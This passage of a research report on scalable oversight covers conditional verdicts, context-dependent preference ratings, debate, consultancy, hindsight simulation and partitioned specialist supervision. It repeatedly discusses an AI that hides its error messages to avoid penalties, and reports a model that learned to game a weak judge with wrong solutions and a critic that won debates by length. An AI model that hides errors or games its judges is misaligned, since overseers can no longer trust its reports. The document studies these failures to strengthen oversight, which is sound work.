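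Overseers might treat the two cases as opposites and score "did not try" +5 after scoring a hidden error −5, because the answers seem like they should balance. Nobody has tested whether people copy values the way they copied probabilities, but the developer can guard against this by telling overseers that the scores need not balance and asking for a short reason for each.

Adding the visible error to the screen as a third imagined case would also help. It would give the overseer a fixed point between the other two, so the cases would no longer look like opposites, and it would ensure that the overseer judges visible and hidden failures in the same way. The task would also no longer be a two-case comparison, the type in which Brandts and Charness found all the clear differences, though that pattern may not hold for verdicts.

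Overseers could judge some fully revealed episodes before they judge imagined ones, as Selten's original procedure suggests. An overseer who has read a few real command histories, and seen what a user does with software that was never installed, has more experience to draw on when imagining the next case.

Chen and Schonger recommend running a pilot study before relying on the strategy method, to find out whether the two methods give different results. For AI oversight, one group would be asked to suppose a hidden error and judge it, and another would judge the same episode after reading its command history. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 63 overseers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. The groups should consist of different people, because an overseer who has already committed to −5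 may repeat it after seeing the truth, as nearly all of the 63 insurance buyers did. The developer would then wrongly conclude that imagining the case made no difference.

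## What preference studies show when the missing context is supplied

Researchers have asked people and AI models to judge language-model answers with and without a stated context, such as who is asking and why. These studies are closer to AI oversight than the economic games are, because the raters judge AI output and developers train models on such ratings. But the hidden fact is usually about the user rather than about what the AI did.

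Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness would suit most people but could mislead someone with high blood pressure. A rater who sees only the question and the answer has to guess which kind of person asked. The chatbot doesn't know either, unlike the AI that discarded its error messages. A verdict that depends on the user's health may therefore penalise the chatbot for bad luck, unless the overseer thinks it should have asked or mentioned the risk. The missing fact is also easier to find out than in the empty log case, because the user can usually supply it.

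### Error from judging and error from guessing

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits the rater's task into two steps, first choosing a context and then judging the answers in that context. The paper shows that the total error is at most the sum of the errors from the two steps.

Let $\Delta_z$ be the amount by which answer A is better than answer B in context $z$, and $p_z$ the probability of that context. If nobody states a context, the right verdict is the average lead, $\Delta = \sum_z p_z \Delta_z$. A rater has only estimates of these quantities, marked here with hats, and arrives at $\hat\Delta = \sum_z \hat p_z \hat\Delta_z$. Subtracting the second sum from the first, then adding and subtracting $\sum_z p_z \hat\Delta_z$, gives

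$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z p_z(\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z) + \sum_z (p_z - \hat p_z)\,\hat\Delta_z$$

The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sum_z p_z\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p_z - \hat p_z|$$

The first term on the right is the error in judging each context, and the second is the error in guessing which context holds.

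In the coffee example, let A be the answer about benefits and B an answer that warns about blood pressure. The numbers are illustrative:

| User | True lead of A | Rater's estimate | True share of users | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 2 | 2.5 | 70% | 90% |
| High blood pressure | −6 | −5 | 30% | 10% |

The true average is $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times (-6) = -0.4$, so B is slightly better for an unknown user. The rater gets $0.9 \times 2.5 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 1.75$ and picks A. The total error is 2.15. Judging contributes $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.65$, and guessing contributes $2.5 \times 0.2 + 5 \times 0.2 = 1.5$. These sum to the total because every mistake in the table favours A.

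If the user says whether they have high blood pressure, the rater no longer has to guess, and the second term disappears. The remaining error is 0.5 for users with normal blood pressure and 1 for those with high blood pressure, or 0.65 on average, and the rater picks the better answer every time. But the added context has to be correct. If a user with high blood pressure is wrongly recorded as normal, the rater gives A a lead of 2.5 when B is better by 6, an error of 8.5.

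The bound can overstate the harm from guessing. If A led by 2 in both contexts, the rater's mistaken percentages would not affect the verdict, but the second term would still be 0.8. Before deciding whether to resolve the missing context, a developer should therefore check whether verdicts differ between contexts.

Even raters who know each user's context can produce misleading data if nobody records it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, with the true values in the table, A would win 88% of comparisons for users with normal blood pressure and almost none for the rest. A would therefore win 62% overall, although B is better on average. Pitis and colleagues note that the usual reward model combines choices across hidden contexts in this way, whereas a developer who has recorded the contexts can average the values instead.

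### Preferences that reverse with the context

Supplying the missing context helps only if the judge uses it. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of contexts that reverse the preference between the same two answers. In one example, the request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, which makes it better for a student in a nutrition class. The other covers the economics of the pizza industry, which makes it better for a student entering a business competition. A judge that ignores the context will get only about half of these preferences right.

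The context came in two forms. A criterion states in a sentence what the answer should do, while a scenario describes the person's situation. These are some of the 2024 results, as the share of preferences that the judge got right:

| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
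| The same Mistral model, trained on such pairs | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People (100 samples of each) | – | 97.0% | 95.0% |

Scenarios were harder because the models had to infer what the person needed, much as people in the bag experiment had to infer what a ball implied. Training removed most of the difficulty, though the training and test data came from the same generator.

The researchers also told judges that they wanted bad examples and that poor answers should get higher ratings. A judge that followed this instruction would disagree with people's ordinary preferences nearly every time. GPT-4 Turbo still agreed with a set of real user preferences 39% of the time, and the small version of Llama 3 Instruct agreed 70% of the time. An AI overseer may therefore give the same verdict whatever it is asked to suppose, and a developer who uses one should check for this.

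Whoever writes the contexts should also not know the verdict. When GPT-4 wrote a plausible context for each of those real preferences, the trained model's agreement with users rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Agreement rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 saw the user's choice before writing the context, but those contexts may simply have given away the answer.

A user's context often stays the same over many requests, so a developer may need to establish it only once. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo simulate five users with different profiles, then infer each profile from a sample of that user's choices. With no profile, the trained model predicted 52.8% of the users' choices. With a profile inferred from 32 choices, it predicted 76.2%, close to the 80.3% it reached with the true profile. Real users may be less consistent than a model simulating them.

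Newer models still have trouble when the right reply depends on the situation. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight models a user's stored preference, a request, and a situation in which the preference either should or should not guide the reply. The models chose among four replies, and a pair of situations counted as a success only if the model chose well in both. Random choice would succeed in 12.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 did best at 66.4%, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, and Grok 4.6 was last at 23.6%.

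When the models had to write their own replies, success fell to between 3.6% and 18.3%. In one example, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit left for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn when it was on the list of replies. When it had to write its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and buy coffee at another shop.

These scores cannot be compared with those from 2024, because the tasks differ and Lu and colleagues tested the models as assistants, not judges. Judging is more like choosing a reply than writing one, which is somewhat reassuring. But the best of these models still got a third of the pairs wrong, even though it had been given the situation.

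### Giving the context to the rater

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested how stating the context changes the way two models compare. They used 1,881 requests that three AI models agreed were missing something important. For each request, they generated up to ten follow-up questions with answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Human raters judged each of three pairs of models on 100 requests, and AI raters judged the pairs on all the requests.

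In one condition, the models answered without any context and only the raters saw it. This is close to a conditional verdict, because the rater judges an existing answer on the supposition that a certain kind of person asked for it. The table shows the first model's lead in win rate, in percentage points:

| Models compared | People, no context | People, with context | AI raters, no context | AI raters, with context |
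|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | −8.5 | −9.7 | −13.9 | +7.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | +21.3 | +9.4 | +0.3 | −9.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | −15.3 | −13.3 | +16.0 | −6.3 |

Supplying the context reversed the AI raters' ranking in all three pairs, though one had been almost a tie, and didn't reverse the human ranking in any. The human ranking did change in two pairs when the answering models also received the context, but those models then wrote new answers, so people were judging different behaviour.

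Raters also agreed with each other more when they saw the context. With three human raters, the average share who sided with the majority rose from 66–71% to 71–75% across the three pairs, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Agreement among AI raters rose by 8 to 11 points, and every increase was significant.

Greater agreement doesn't mean the AI raters became more accurate. They preferred the same model as people in two of the three pairs before they saw the context, but in only one afterwards. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI raters explicitly check whether an answer meets each stated condition, which magnifies small differences between answers, whereas people declare more ties.

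Raters who saw the context also had to mark whether each answer satisfied each condition before giving an overall preference. This checklist may have caused some of the change in their judgments. It might also explain why they mentioned style and other surface features 5 to 7 percentage points less often when they gave their reasons.

The raters described so far each judged one context per request. In a separate analysis, an AI rater scored each GPT-4o answer under every value of a context, for example supposing the user was a beginner, then an expert. The answers seemed to suit beginners better than experts, and Western users with middle or high incomes better than others. A single average score would have hidden these differences. But the AI's ratings matched human ratings only moderately for culture and age (correlations of 0.53 and 0.65) and weakly for income (0.28), so the pattern for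 income is doubtful.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

Sometimes the missing context is what the question means. Whether a comment is toxic may depend on whether "toxic" includes sarcasm, and a rater who must answer yes or no has to pick one reading. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with a *response set*, in which the rater marks every answer that some reasonable reading supports.

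Suppose 100 people rate each of two comments:

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | "Toxic" under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comment | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Second comment | 10 | 30 | 60 | 40 |

The last column assumes that people who consider both answers reasonable split evenly when they have to choose. Forced choice then gives the same result for both comments. But 40 people think the first comment could reasonably count as toxic, and 70 think the second could. A moderator who removes any comment that at least half of raters think could reasonably count as toxic should keep the first and remove the second.

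Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task leaves nothing open, for example by including a "maybe" option and telling raters when to use it. Otherwise, infinitely many combinations of response sets fit the same choices. Lang and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in feedback on partial observations, and in both cases collecting more answers to the same question doesn't resolve it.

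They then tested how this affects the choice of an AI judge, using eight language models on 11 rating tasks. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's forced choices best, and Mistral Small came seventh. When the researchers instead compared decisions based on response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% less consistent with people.

However, the researchers had only forced choices from people, not response sets. They varied an assumption about how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, so the 30% is what could happen under a plausible assumption. They did collect response sets from the AI judges. When forced to choose, a judge that answered "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent" between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the judge.

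In these experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items was enough to correct most of the damage to judge selection. A developer could do this and keep using forced choices for everything else.

Response sets are still less informative than conditional verdicts. A rater who marks both "toxic" and "not toxic" has not said which reading supports which answer. If the developer later decides that sarcasm counts, the two marks do not settle whether to remove the comment, whereas a verdict for each reading would.

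### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

An AI that doesn't know what the user means can ask, but its question is hard to rate because the benefit comes only after the user replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary labelling teaches models to guess, because annotators may prefer a complete answer to a clarifying question even though the answer assumes one interpretation of the request.

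Under their alternative, several annotators who interpret a request differently each answer the AI's question according to their own reading, then judge whether the AI's final answer is the one they wanted. If a request has four readings, an immediate answer can satisfy one annotator in four. If asking a question leads to the right answer for three of them, it scores three in four, so training favours asking. If the scores are equal, training favours the immediate answer because it saves the user's time.

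Each of these annotators judges the reading they actually have, so they don't have to suppose anything. A developer could apply the same idea to medical advice by showing it to people who have the condition, instead of asking healthy people to imagine having it.

Zhang and colleagues used simulated annotators and took the readings from datasets in which people had found several correct answers to one question. Training on the new labels instead of ordinary ones improved three small language models by 4 to 5% on a measure of how many readings they answered correctly. The method has not yet been shown to work with real annotators, who may misunderstand the AI's question or tire of the longer procedure.

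The AI must decide whether to ask a clarifying question before anyone knows which reading is right, so the verdicts on that question have to be averaged over the readings. Zhang and colleagues created one simulated user for each distinct answer, so a reading that one user in a hundred has in mind counts as much as the most common one. This equal weighting reintroduces the error from guessing how likely each context is.

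Later studies also test answers against a fixed interpretation of the question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a simulated user that is given a question's intended meaning and judges, yes or no, whether the AI's reply fits it. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) turned 1,142 ambiguous questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each interpretation. GPT-5.4 usually answered immediately, and only 32% of its conversations had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

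Telling the model to ask whenever a request was ambiguous reduced wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But conversations became more than twice as long, repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, and the share of conversations with none of these faults fell to 25%. A prompt that the researchers refined by studying earlier failures raised that share to 39%. Accuracy at the end of the conversation changed little, so an overseer who judged only the final answer would miss most of these differences.

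The AI can also let the user choose between interpretations of a request. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) prompts a model to list up to five interpretations and answer each one. An overseer can then judge each answer against its stated interpretation.

### Whether more questions produce invented answers

All these methods require more judgments from people, who may not have that many opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the responses developers collect often do not reflect real preferences. They draw on decades of research in which people answered survey questions they had no opinion about, or formed a preference on the spot from whatever came to mind. In a classic 1964 study, many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave nearly unrelated answers.

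A serious objection to conditional verdicts is that overseers may invent opinions to fill in the form. An overseer may have a settled view on whether an AI should hide errors, but none on how much worse it is to hide an error that also damaged a log file nobody reads. If the form asks about that case, the overseer will enter a number anyway. A form with ten cases could then contain two real opinions and eight invented ones, and training would treat them all alike.

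Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of the problem in two datasets of human judgments on AI output. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random noise alone should mostly cancel out in an average, so the inconsistent annotators must have leaned in some direction. The remaining annotators were not necessarily right, though. The two groups may also have had different values, in which case removing one discarded real opinions.

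An answer invented without the missing context can still have some value. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts can have a real but weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. They distinguish this from having no preference and from giving answers that follow irrelevant features, such as the order of the options.

Even when asked for a single verdict, an overseer with no view on hidden errors has to invent one to score the empty log, and also has to guess how likely an error is. Conditional verdicts make an invented view easier to detect. If an overseer scores the same empty log −0.5 in March and −2 in May, they may have grown more suspicious without changing their values. If they score a hidden error −5 in March and +1 in May, suspicion can't explain the difference, because they were asked to suppose the same thing both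 times.

Developers can repeat some cases after a few weeks, reword others and change the order. They can also offer "I have no view" as an answer, which greatly changes the pattern of answers in ordinary surveys. If most overseers choose it for a case, that case might need a specialist, or a discussion of what the developer wants, before it gets a score.

Consistency checks will miss overseers who understand the question differently from the developer. An overseer who takes "good behaviour" to mean "finished the task" could score consistently and pass every check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend finding out how annotators interpret the criteria. With a small group of overseers, this could be as simple as asking them to explain a few of their scores.

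## Oversight experiments with hidden information, and ways to reveal it

An overseer giving conditional verdicts judges each possible hidden state without being told which one is real. A developer can instead try to reveal more of the hidden state first, then ask for a single verdict. Researchers have tried having a second AI point out what the first one left out, simulating the consequences of the AI's behaviour, and dividing the checking among specialists. These methods belong to *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot fully check.

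### Debate, consultancy and hidden passages

In a *debate*, two AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Pointing out the other's false claims helps an AI win, so honesty should be the better strategy as long as it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In *consultancy*, a single AI argues for one answer while the judge questions it. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a worst case of RLHF, where the rater also hears from only one side.

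To score the judges, experimenters need questions whose answers they know but the judges cannot work out alone. In the *hidden-passage design*, these questions come from reading comprehension tests. The debaters read a short story, but the judge sees only a question about it, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and whatever they quote from the story.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as debaters, many from a university debating team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the quotes in each round covered at most about 2% of a typical story. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, the two methods did equally well. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got better results from AI debaters. Human judges were right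 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. A program marked the quotes that matched the story, so debaters could choose their evidence but could not pass off invented quotes as real.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended this to nine tasks, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It clearly beat a judge answering alone only on tasks where a text was hidden from the judge, and even then it did not beat a judge who could read the text. On mathematics, code and logic tasks, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave a small advantage or none over the judge alone.

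Much of debate's early success came from revealing evidence that the judge lacked, and an overseer looking at an empty log needs the same help. A debater could quote `2>/dev/null` from the command history, and a program could verify the quote.

In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues also tested *open consultancy*, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. Judges were as convinced when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one, so training on their verdicts would reinforce the AI's mistakes.

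### Judges with prior beliefs

Nobody has prior beliefs about an obscure short story, but overseers often have them about an AI or its subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. They judged claims about matters such as the effectiveness of cloth masks, before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The judges did not know what fact-checkers had concluded, and the AIs had reference sources to cite. Each method had 448 sessions. These are the percentages of correct judgments:

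| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Consultancy made mainstream judges worse, and among sceptics the gap between debate and consultancy could be due to chance. A single persuasive AI had a lot of influence, since only 49% of judges who began with the right answer were still right at the end when the consultant argued against it.

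Overseers are more likely to face an AI that is usually right than a consultant that is wrong half the time, and they may trust it too much. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave a probability for each of two answers, read the answer of a 2023 version of GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was right most of the time, but not on which questions. The only obstacle to finding the truth was the difficulty of the questions, which the researchers had reworded so that people couldn't simply look them up.

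Half of the participants also received research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model was right 75% of the time, so people who accepted its answer would have done as well without any research.

The research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many treated finding no contradicting evidence as confirmation. One reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Specialists reviewed the research questions for the model's wrong answers and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

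An overseer's conditional verdicts should be less open to this bias, because believing the AI's account makes a hidden error seem less likely but no less bad. The bias could still affect whoever resolves the case. An engineer who has read the AI's explanation that it did not try, and then finds nothing suspicious in a long command history, may become more confident than the search justifies. The developer could withhold the explanation and ask the engineer to write down, before searching, what the history would contain if the AI had hidden an error.

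*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with human judges, which had 507 participants and hid no text from them. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half of the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Guessing would score 50%, so judges who had watched a debate were only 7.6 percentage points above chance.

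Combining several people's answers after the debate, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what separates the successes from the failures. A stronger AI solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker AI judged the solution. The judge saw the whole problem and the solution, but not the result of the automatic check that determined whether it was correct. In consultancy, the solver defended its answer. In debate, a second copy of the stronger AI also read the solution and argued that it was right or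 wrong, depending on which it believed.

The table shows how many points debate added to the judge's score, which is out of 100 and weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked in consultancy | Judge checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
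| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic had no real advantage and the judge often just summarised the arguments. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

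Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, and the critic's opening statement was enough to produce it. Later rebuttals changed almost nothing.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give two examples in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plainer account of the same work. In one, a program had to build a tree of n nodes whose branches had a given total size, but its test for impossible requests was too weak. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out that the total can never be below 2n − 1, so a request for three nodes with a total of 3 is impossible, the judge confirmed this itself and rejected the program. In the other, the critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was zero, but the judge wrote out a special-case check that the program did not contain and dismissed the objection.

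An overseer reviewing an empty log may need the same kind of help. If nobody has thought to ask whether the AI discarded its error messages, a critic with access to the command history could raise the question.

These experiments measured the quality of verdicts, not what an AI learns from them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge, which saw neither the answer key nor the model's private reasoning. When the judge read only the solution, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic also argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not fall after its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training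 on the answer key itself reached 77.3%.

But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers capped its critiques at 150 words.

### Simulating the consequences first

The shopping study by Liang and colleagues, in which buyers lowered their ratings after learning what they had bought, tested a method called *hindsight simulation*. A rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the AI can influence that prediction by sounding optimistic. The developer therefore has a model simulate what the user would do next and what would happen, and shows the rater this simulated outcome before the rater gives a verdict. The simulator works out the consequences without reading the AI's sales pitch, so the AI gains nothing by exaggerating.

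A language model acted as the shopper and supplied about 10,000 comparisons for training. The researchers then tested the chatbots on people. They scored each purchase −1 if the product lacked the required feature and otherwise up to 1, depending on its price. Buying nothing scored 0. Shoppers averaged 0.43 with the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings and −0.16 with the one trained on immediate ratings. With the hindsight chatbot, 23% regretted their decision, compared with 64% with the other. The hindsight chatbot also did better on hallucination and privacy tests unrelated to shopping.

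Showing a rater a simulated outcome is close to asking for a conditional verdict, except that the simulator determines which case the rater judges. This method works well if the simulator has access to the relevant facts. In the shopping experiment, the outcome depended on whether the product had the required feature, which the researchers knew because they had created the products.

The empty log is a harder case. A simulator given only the log has no more information than the overseer about whether the AI hid an error. If 30% of such logs come from an AI that hid one, a well-calibrated simulator will show the overseer a user with missing software and no warning in 30% of its simulations. The verdicts will average −1.5, just as if the developer had weighted conditional verdicts by that rate. An AI that hid an error and an AI that was right not to try still get the same average score, and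 −1.5 is low enough to encourage pointless attempts. The simulator needs the command history to distinguish the two. With it, the overseer's verdict is nearly an informed one, except that the consequences are simulated instead of observed. The method's main advantage in that case is that nobody has to wait months for the real consequences.

Showing the rater how things turned out also makes outcome bias more likely. To help the rater judge the AI's decision rather than its luck, the developer could show several simulated outcomes of the same decision, in proportion to their probability.

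### Specialists who only rule things out

Some questions need more expertise than any one person has. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but certain that the problem is not the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such answers to measure how often an AI is right.

Suppose a question has $K$ possible answers, and each answer has a specialist. For each question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether their answer is the correct one. Usually they say no. If the AI's answer is wrong, it is one of $K-1$ wrong answers, and each of these is equally likely to be the one the specialist ruled out. So if the AI's accuracy is $A$, the share $h$ of rejections that rule out the AI's own answer is

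$$h = \frac{1 - A}{K - 1}$$

and therefore

$$A = 1 - (K-1)\,h$$

If there are four possible answers and 20 of 300 rejections rule out the AI's answer, the estimated accuracy is $1 - 3 \times 20/300 = 80\%$, and nobody has had to solve a whole problem to get this estimate.

Each rejection carries little information, so the method needs many of them. To match the precision of one full answer, the developer needs

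$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

rejections. This is 3.5 for an AI that is 80% accurate on questions with four answers. It is 71 for an AI that is 20% accurate on questions with 16 answers, roughly the situation in one of the paper's tests, which asked a model to identify a company's industry from its financial report.

On medical exam questions, 300 rejections gave an average estimate of 92.7%, which matched the result from the full answer key. On a broader exam, the average was also close (77% compared with 78%), but estimates from separate runs differed by many points. Yin and colleagues also used the rejections to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting agents outperformed hand-made designs. The researchers generated the rejections from known answers instead of using real specialists, so the simulated specialists never made a mistake or disagreed about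 where one field ends and another begins.

A developer could use this method to check an AI that reports on its own behaviour. Suppose the AI must explain each empty log by choosing one of four cases, and a different specialist can recognise each case in the records. If 5% of rejections rule out the AI's explanation, its explanations are right 85% of the time. However, average accuracy can be high even when the AI fails in the cases that matter. An AI that hides an error in 10% of episodes, and lies about all of those and no others, gives the right explanation 90% of the time but never reveals a hidden error.

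The specialists' confirmations would expose it. Of 1,000 empty logs, about 250 would go to the specialist who can recognise hidden errors, and that specialist would find about 25. The developer could then see that the AI had given a false explanation for each one.

### How these methods compare with conditional verdicts

| Method | Main cost | Reliance on the AI's honesty | Need for later truth |
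|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | The judge's time on every episode | High | None |
| Debate | The judge's time on every episode, and a second AI | Lower, if the opponent exposes lies and a program checks quotes | None |
| Hindsight simulation | Building an accurate simulator, and a verdict on each simulated outcome | Low, if the AI cannot influence the simulator | None |
| Partitioned supervision | Many short answers from specialists | None | None, but specialists must recognise their own case |
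| Conditional verdicts | Several verdicts per type of log, and an investigation of each episode | None for the verdicts, but high if the AI's own report resolves the case | Always |

The last column applies to using each method. To test any of them, researchers still need questions whose answers they know.

Debate suits a one-off decision where nobody will ever establish the truth. Conditional verdicts take less work than debate when the same few cases come up thousands of times, because the developer can reuse the verdicts but would need a new debate for each command history.

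Debate and partitioned supervision help establish facts, such as whether the AI hid an error, but not how bad hiding it was. An overseer can judge that through conditional verdicts, so combining the approaches could work better than using either alone.

### Using debate to settle which case holds

The overseer could first give its verdict for each possibility: −5 for a hidden error and 0 for not trying. Two AIs with access to the command history would then debate which happened, quoting lines that a program can check. A judge would decide between them, and the matching verdict would apply. Because the overseer gives its verdicts before the debate, the debaters could influence the decision about what happened but not how the overseer scores each possibility.

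The judge's mistakes do the same harm as any other errors in resolution. Showing an error scores −1, so the AI gains by making pointless attempts if the judge misjudges more than 20% of the episodes in which the AI did not try for hidden errors. To prevent this, a judge who is equally accurate whether or not the AI tried must be right more than 80% of the time.

The human judges in the hidden-passage experiments were on both sides of this threshold, depending on the method:

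| Experiment | Method | Judge's accuracy | Average score for hiding an error | Average score for not trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Debate | 84% | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| Michael and colleagues | Consultancy | 74% | −3.7 | −1.3 |
| Khan and colleagues | Debate | 88% | −4.4 | −0.6 |
| Khan and colleagues | Consultancy | 78% | −3.9 | −1.1 |

The AI learns the right behaviour with debate. With consultancy, it still learns not to hide errors, but even when it is right not to try, it would do better to make a hopeless attempt and reveal the error. A 10-point difference in the judge's accuracy is enough to change what the AI learns.

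These judges answered questions about stories, so the figures may not carry over to command histories. In the experiments where judges relied on expertise or had to work against their prior beliefs, accuracy after debate was below 80%, even when several people voted. If a judge were only 70% accurate, not trying would score −1.5 on average.

The developer can reduce this problem by letting the judge report a probability. Judges did this in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, under a scoring rule that rewarded honest probabilities and subtracted a small penalty for each extra round of debate. A judge who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden error would give an honest AI a score of −0.5 instead of risking a −5. The developer could also audit the episodes in which the judge was least sure. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate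 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, so confidence is a useful but imperfect guide to which episodes to audit.

Debate could also help write the list of cases. The developer would reward one AI for describing a possible hidden state that the list doesn't cover and that would change the overseer's verdict. The overseer would judge this new case, and the developer would add it to the list. This addresses the danger that an AI will find an unlisted way to hide its errors.

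### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have asked overseers of an AI for conditional verdicts and compared them with single or informed ones. Some come close. The shopping study by Liang and colleagues collected single and informed verdicts but no conditional ones. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed some of their 192 participants an argument for each possible answer, but asked only which answer was right. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not see the arguments and 75% for the AI alone.

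Newer oversight tests also require a single judgment. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an AI supervisor watches an agent do office work in a simulation and decides, before each irreversible action, whether to let it proceed or intervene. The supervisor does not know whether the run will succeed, and unnecessary interventions count against it. That decision combines how likely it thinks a mistake is with how bad the mistake would be.

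The form of the question may well affect the answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people choose between two texts, then secretly reversed their choices, and 91% of the reversals went unnoticed. People who miss such a reversal may not have had a firm preference, so a different question could easily have produced a different answer.

### A proposal for a direct test

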